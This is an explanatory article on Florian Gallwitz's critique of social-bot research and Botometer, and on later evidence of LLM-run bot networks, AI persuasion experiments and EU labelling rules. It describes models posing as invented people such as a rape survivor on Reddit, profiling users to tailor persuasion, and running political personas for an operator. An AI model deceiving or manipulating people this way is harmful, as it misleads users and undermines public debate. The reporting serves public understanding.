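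The definition matters less for the two samples than this suggests. In the party sample, Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts that had, or might have, posted through other platforms or games. If all eight counted as bots, 93 percent of the sample would still be false positives. In the vaccine sample, they had already separated out the five automated accounts, and the other 96 percent showed no automation.

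The definition of a social bot matters more for Gallwitz's wider claim that nobody has found one. In his 2020 statement, he counted an account as a social bot only if it interacted automatically with users, though automatically liking or retweeting posts that contained certain words would have been enough. He discussed a network of about 70 fake accounts, uncovered by *BuzzFeed* in 2018, that praised homoeopathy in identical phrases. One person apparently ran them, possibly with some automation, but Gallwitz did not count them as social bots because they had apparently not interacted automatically with real users. Someone worried about manipulation might find that distinction unimportant.

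*Demystifying Social Bots* (Assenmacher, Clever and colleagues, 2020) covers the tools people could buy or download from online markets, including the darknet, and public code collections. Most of these tools automated single tasks, such as liking or sharing posts, and autonomous "opinion machines" were not readily available. This supports Gallwitz's doubts about bots that could argue like people, but it also shows that tools for simpler automation were easy to get. The researchers also warned that estimates of the number of bots, including the 9 to 15 percent, remained partly speculation.

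Cresci and his colleagues' strongest objection concerns the scope of the 2022 paper, in which Gallwitz and Kreil tested a single detector but concluded that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed". Other methods look for groups of accounts that act together, and Cresci and his colleagues cite cases in which platforms removed accounts that researchers had identified as malicious bots. They are wrong, however, to name the 2022 paper as an example of critics training unrealistically simple detectors of their own, because it describes no such detector.

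The two sides are closer on how to use a detector than their tone suggests. In *Botometer 101* (2022), an introduction for social scientists, Botometer's developers accuse unnamed critics of picking out errors and attacking a straw man. They also acknowledge that the tool is weaker on inactive accounts and on languages other than English, and advise researchers to check their thresholds by hand. Their later guide, *Social Bots* (2023), recommends labelling a batch of accounts from the debate under study and training a new classifier on them. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem". They cite earlier warnings, including a study Keller and Klinger co-wrote that compares three detection methods.

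In the 2020 statement, Gallwitz wrote that he could not say how far incompetence explained the results and how far an intent to deceive did, but that the evidence strongly suggested intent in at least some publications. His reason was that when he questioned authors, they seemed fully aware that the accounts they had counted were not social bots. In *The Rise and Fall of "Social Bot" Research*, the summary of a talk, Gallwitz (2021) accused researchers of regularly withholding raw data to hide the failure of their methods.

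He has not backed this up with evidence that others can check. The 2022 paper calls the authors' supposed awareness an "impression" and quotes no correspondence. Researchers may also refuse to name accounts because they worry about privacy, or because they believe in their results and distrust the person asking. Dunn did share his data, and Gallwitz and Kreil thanked him. They published lists of the accounts they had inspected, so others can check their judgements.

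Assenmacher and Grimme (2023), in *Social Bot*, answered the accusations with a cartoon in which social bots do not exist and the people who study them are greedy conspiracy theorists. They agreed that Botometer was a weak method of detection, but replied that social bots, in the sense of automated accounts, do exist. They added that these bots are simpler than many people assume and are only one tool of disinformation. Cresci and colleagues called the claims in the 2022 paper sensationalist, but they agreed with Gallwitz and Kreil about openness and recommended that researchers share their lists of accounts along with the scores.

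### Bot research since 2023

Botometer stopped scoring live Twitter accounts after the platform, now called X, ended free data access for researchers in 2023. In a June 2024 notice in its *Botometer X Python API*, OSoMe, the Indiana University group that runs Botometer, describes the tool's successor as an archive of scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. According to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*, users can also get new scores if they provide the data themselves.

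Researchers continued to count flagged accounts as bots after the criticism. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, a December 2022 study of tweets about the COVID-19 pandemic, mentions that Botometer's scores are imprecise but treats every account above a threshold as a social bot. Based on about 200 million users across seven events, Carley (2025) reports that bots produce 20 percent of the chatter about global events. That percentage depends on the detector's error rates, as Keller and Klinger's did.

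Some other researchers now look for coordinated behaviour, whether by people or programs, so they don't have to decide whether each account is a bot. Ng and Carley (2025), in *Social Cyber Geographical Worldwide Inventory of Bots*, extended the count to bots around the world because most earlier studies had covered a single country. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (2026) classifies bots on Reddit. Researchers now have less data to work with, although the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give them access on reasonable request. Bots that run on large language models have also made detection harder.

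## What has he said about artificial intelligence, and how has it held up?

Gallwitz's fullest documented statement on artificial intelligence is his written evidence on social bots for the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, dated 14 February 2020. The commission consisted of 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. Parliament's technology assessment office, TAB, had already prepared a paper on bots for a public discussion in January 2017, based on interviews with experts from research, public authorities, political parties, the press and business. Gallwitz took his definition of a social bot from the study that followed in April.

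He told the commission that unrealistic ideas about AI had helped spread the belief in social bots. He thought people vastly overestimated how well machines could converse, and that many bot researchers lacked the most basic understanding of machine learning. He was describing the technology of 2020 and made no forecast, so later progress doesn't refute his description, though it limits how long his conclusions remained useful.

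### What chatbots could do

Since he had never found a social bot, Gallwitz tried to imagine building one, using his experience with dialogue systems. He wrote that customer service chatbots still took a great deal of manual work. When users can type anything, the range of possible inputs is enormous. Even on a narrow subject, developers needed repeated rounds of building and testing to handle that range roughly, and machine learning hardly helped. The resulting systems could pass a customer to the right adviser or fill in a flight number, but he called a sensible political discussion "fernab der Realität" (far from reality).

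His example was Mitsuku, a chatbot that had repeatedly won awards as the best in the world. Its programmer had written 350,000 lines of code over 13 years to create an illusion of a human partner that usually ended at the first question of any depth. Mitsuku only made small talk. A bot for a current political debate would take weeks to develop, and by then the debate would be over. Bots like Mitsuku would also soon repeat themselves word for word, which Twitter could easily detect.

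This was a fair description of the chatbots companies were using in early 2020, but researchers had already gone further. About two weeks before his statement, Google presented Meena, a neural network trained on public social media conversations. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked people whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Averaged over the two questions, Meena scored 79 percent, humans 86 percent and Mitsuku 56 percent. Machine learning had therefore produced a better chatbot than Mitsuku's 13 years of manual development, at least for small talk. However, Google did not release Meena, so nobody outside the company could have built a bot with it.

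In February 2019, a computer system had also argued about politics in public, when IBM's Project Debater spoke in favour of subsidised preschools against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, and responded to his arguments. Natarajan won the audience vote. IBM had spent years on the system, and the debate followed a fixed format of short speeches. "Far from reality" was therefore too strong a description of what the best laboratories could do, but about right for what was available to someone who wanted to run hundreds of fake accounts.

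Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich suggested that secret services might have much better technology than the public knew of. Gallwitz thought this needed no serious discussion, and he had good reason to reject a claim without evidence. But published research was already ahead of the products he knew, so the argument did not require secret technology. Developers outside the laboratories soon got access to that research.

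OpenAI began to offer access to its large language model GPT-3 in June 2020. That October, an account using the model posted on r/AskReddit, Reddit's large question forum, roughly once a minute for about a week. Another user became suspicious because the account posted long answers so quickly. Large language models can now discuss almost any political subject at length and take in news from the same day. They also phrase a point differently each time, so a search for identical posts no longer catches bots that use them. None of the technical obstacles that Gallwitz described would stop a bot operator today.

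### Whether manipulative bots existed

Some researchers agreed with Gallwitz that bots could not hold conversations, but maintained that simple bots spread prepared messages or retweeted other people's. Gallwitz replied that such bots would be counterproductive. Reach on Twitter, he argued, depends on having many followers and writing posts that are interesting, funny, original or provocative enough to share. A bot's posts would be predictable and repetitive, so the more it posted, the faster it would lose followers. He thought anyone who wanted to sway a whole country would do better to hire witty writers.

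He also considered whether large numbers of accounts without followers could push a topic into Twitter's trends. He thought Twitter's algorithms were apparently sophisticated enough to resist this, for example by factoring in users' reputations.

His first argument assumes that the operator wants people to read the bots' posts. But in an attack on Russian protesters in December 2011, the posts only had to bury what the protesters wrote, so repetitive ones were good enough. In *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, Thomas, Grier and Paxson (2012) describe 25,860 fraudulent accounts that sent about 440,000 tweets into discussions of the disputed parliamentary election.

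Evidence from Turkey refutes the argument about trends. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2021) found more than 19,000 fake trends and over 108,000 accounts that had helped create them. The accounts, some of them hijacked from real people, posted a chosen phrase among random words and deleted the tweets almost immediately, but Twitter's algorithm still counted them. This method produced at least 47 percent of the top five daily trends in Turkey. Hardly anyone saw the posts, so the operators didn't need to make them interesting.

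Gallwitz might not count these accounts as social bots, because his definition required automated interaction with users. But he also wrote that simple political bots, which spread messages without conversing, apparently did not exist either, and this was wrong for Twitter as a whole. The error does not affect his manual checks of Botometer's results, because they concerned particular lists of accounts. He also accepted that Twitter still had many commercial fake accounts, probably highly automated, that advertised pornography or cryptocurrency fraud.

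Since 2023, investigators have documented accounts that large language models write for or help to run:

- Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that apparently used ChatGPT. Some gave themselves away by posting the model's standard refusals. They mainly promoted suspicious websites, many of them about cryptocurrency.
- Researchers at Clemson University reported in October 2024 on 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times that year. The accounts used language models to write replies in support of Donald Trump and other Republican candidates.
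- Anthropic reported in April 2025 that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to manage more than 100 political personas on social media. Claude also decided when an account should comment on, like or share a real user's post.

The last case meets every part of Gallwitz's definition of a social bot. The Clemson case shows how his argument about followers doesn't hold for accounts that use large language models to write replies, because a reply under a popular post can reach that post's readers even if the account has no followers.

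Detection methods have also had to change. Researchers at the German universities of Paderborn and Münster have developed a new way to expose AI-generated campaigns, according to Universität Paderborn's *KI-generierte Kampagnen in sozialen Medien sichtbar machen* (2024).

### Whether bots changed anyone's mind

Gallwitz told the commission that social bots had no relevance in social media debates. When it asked whether there was evidence that bots had influenced a political debate or an election in any country, he answered only "Nein".

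Other German researchers doubted the influence of bots without denying that they existed. Martin Emmer, a professor of media and communication studies, told Freie Universität Berlin in 2019 that it was "certainly exaggerated" to think bots could directly swing an election by about five percent. Simon Hegelich also thought people often overestimated the danger, according to a summary by the Technical University of Munich (TUM) of his interview with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. He worried that bots could make some topics seem more relevant than they are. The fake trends in Turkey could have had that effect without persuading anyone of an argument.

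Experiments now show that large language models can persuade people who talk to them. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. The models changed opinions considerably more in conversation than with a single written message. They were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

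Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether conversations with AI models could sway voters before real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than political advertisements had in earlier studies. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

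Participants in both studies had agreed to the conversation and were paid for it. A social media user can ignore a stranger's reply, so these results measure what a bot could achieve once it has someone's attention.

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether large language models could persuade people who did not know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by the models on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. In some comments, the models posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor and a rape survivor. For one group of comments, another model first estimated the age, gender and political views of the user receiving the reply from that user's earlier posts.

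Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, the models earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters, and no user said they suspected that a machine had written the comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

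The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because the human rate includes people who wrote a quick remark without trying hard to persuade. The forum also attracts people who are willing to change their minds, and a delta shows what someone thought that day, not a month later. A researcher checked the comments before they were posted, so the accounts were not fully automatic. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against relying on Gallwitz's 2020 advice that a glance at an account's posts is usually enough to recognise a human. He had listed irony, comments on shared links and sensible remarks on current events as signs mostly far beyond automation, but large language models can produce all of them.

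There is much less evidence of influence outside experiments. The operation that Anthropic described reached tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of its posts went viral. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five covert campaigns had used its models, but none appeared to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. Companies can only report the campaigns they find, and a successful one may be harder to find. In January 2026, Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could soon infiltrate communities and create the appearance of a consensus. Their warning is about what such groups could do, not about measured effects on votes. Gallwitz's doubts about the influence of bots have therefore held up better than his claim that there were no bots.

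### Regulation and labelling

The commission also asked what lawmakers should do about social bots. Gallwitz answered that no measures, including a ban during election campaigns, were necessary. He said that if anyone had to act, it was Twitter, which could check telephone numbers and internet addresses or look for duplicate tweets.

He called mandatory labelling of social bots absurd, for three reasons. The bots apparently did not exist, so the rule would be like setting flight corridors for UFOs. If they did exist, their operators would be trying to deceive people and would no more label them than a pickpocket would wear a badge. And a law against them would support what he considered a harmful conspiracy theory.

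The German states were already preparing such a duty. Their *Medienstaatsvertrag* (state media treaty), in force since 7 November 2020, requires a clear notice on automated posts in social networks if the account looks as though a person runs it. The rule applies whether or not anyone intends to manipulate, so it covers much more than social bots. Gallwitz mentions Daniel Schwerd, a former member of a state parliament, whose account automatically posted links to parliamentary news and to a satirical magazine under his own name. The treaty's wording could cover harmless posts like these, and a manipulator abroad has little reason to obey it.

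The European Union had no AI law in 2020. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design conversational systems to tell users they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated content so that software can detect it, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to give providers more time for systems already on the market. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

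The comparison with pickpockets is still the best objection to these rules. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the notice and reword the text to remove a hidden mark. But the comparison applies less well to known operators with a reputation to lose, such as companies, political parties or the Zurich researchers. Rules for the companies that develop AI systems also don't depend on the honesty of each user. His objection that there was nothing to label no longer applies.

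### His public role since 2018

After his first interviews about bots in December 2018, Gallwitz documented his investigations on his Twitter account, @FlorianGallwitz. Much of this work concerned accusations in the news rather than academic studies. In November 2019, *The Times* of London reported an "army" of bots among the followers of British politicians, based on account names that ended in eight digits. Gallwitz pointed out that Twitter automatically gave most new users such names. That same month, people blamed bots for a wave of new accounts hostile to Evo Morales, the ousted president of Bolivia. Gallwitz found that Morales's opponents had circulated instructions on Facebook for joining Twitter.

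He also objected to these accusations on political grounds. He told the commission that "bot" had become a term of abuse for people with the wrong opinions. The day before the date of his statement, the Social Democrats in the parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia had complained on Twitter of an attack by "fake bots" with pictures of dogs. He found one critical comment on Facebook, from a woman with a dog in her profile picture. Gallwitz and Kreil had already suggested in the *Tagesspiegel* in June 2019 that a sinister "botmaster" was an attractively simple explanation for unwelcome political developments.

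This criticism does not depend on how advanced AI is. Large language models make it easier to believe a false accusation that someone is a bot, because a fluent post no longer proves that a person wrote it. The media researcher Gregor Wiedemann writes in Leibniz-HBI's *Glossary Entry on “Social Bots”* that findings range from bots writing a quarter of all election posts to no bots at all, so people can use bot research to support very different positions.

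Gallwitz gave a talk in English at the Chaos Computer Club's online congress on 30 December 2021. It dealt with supposed bot armies in the election of Donald Trump, the Brexit referendum and the COVID-19 pandemic.

These documented statements all predate ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. There is no sourced statement by Gallwitz on ChatGPT, superintelligence or the risk of human extinction from AI, and his 2020 criticism of inflated claims about chatbots does not show what he thinks about these subjects. There is also no confirmed article by him in the German edition of the technology magazine *WIRED*.
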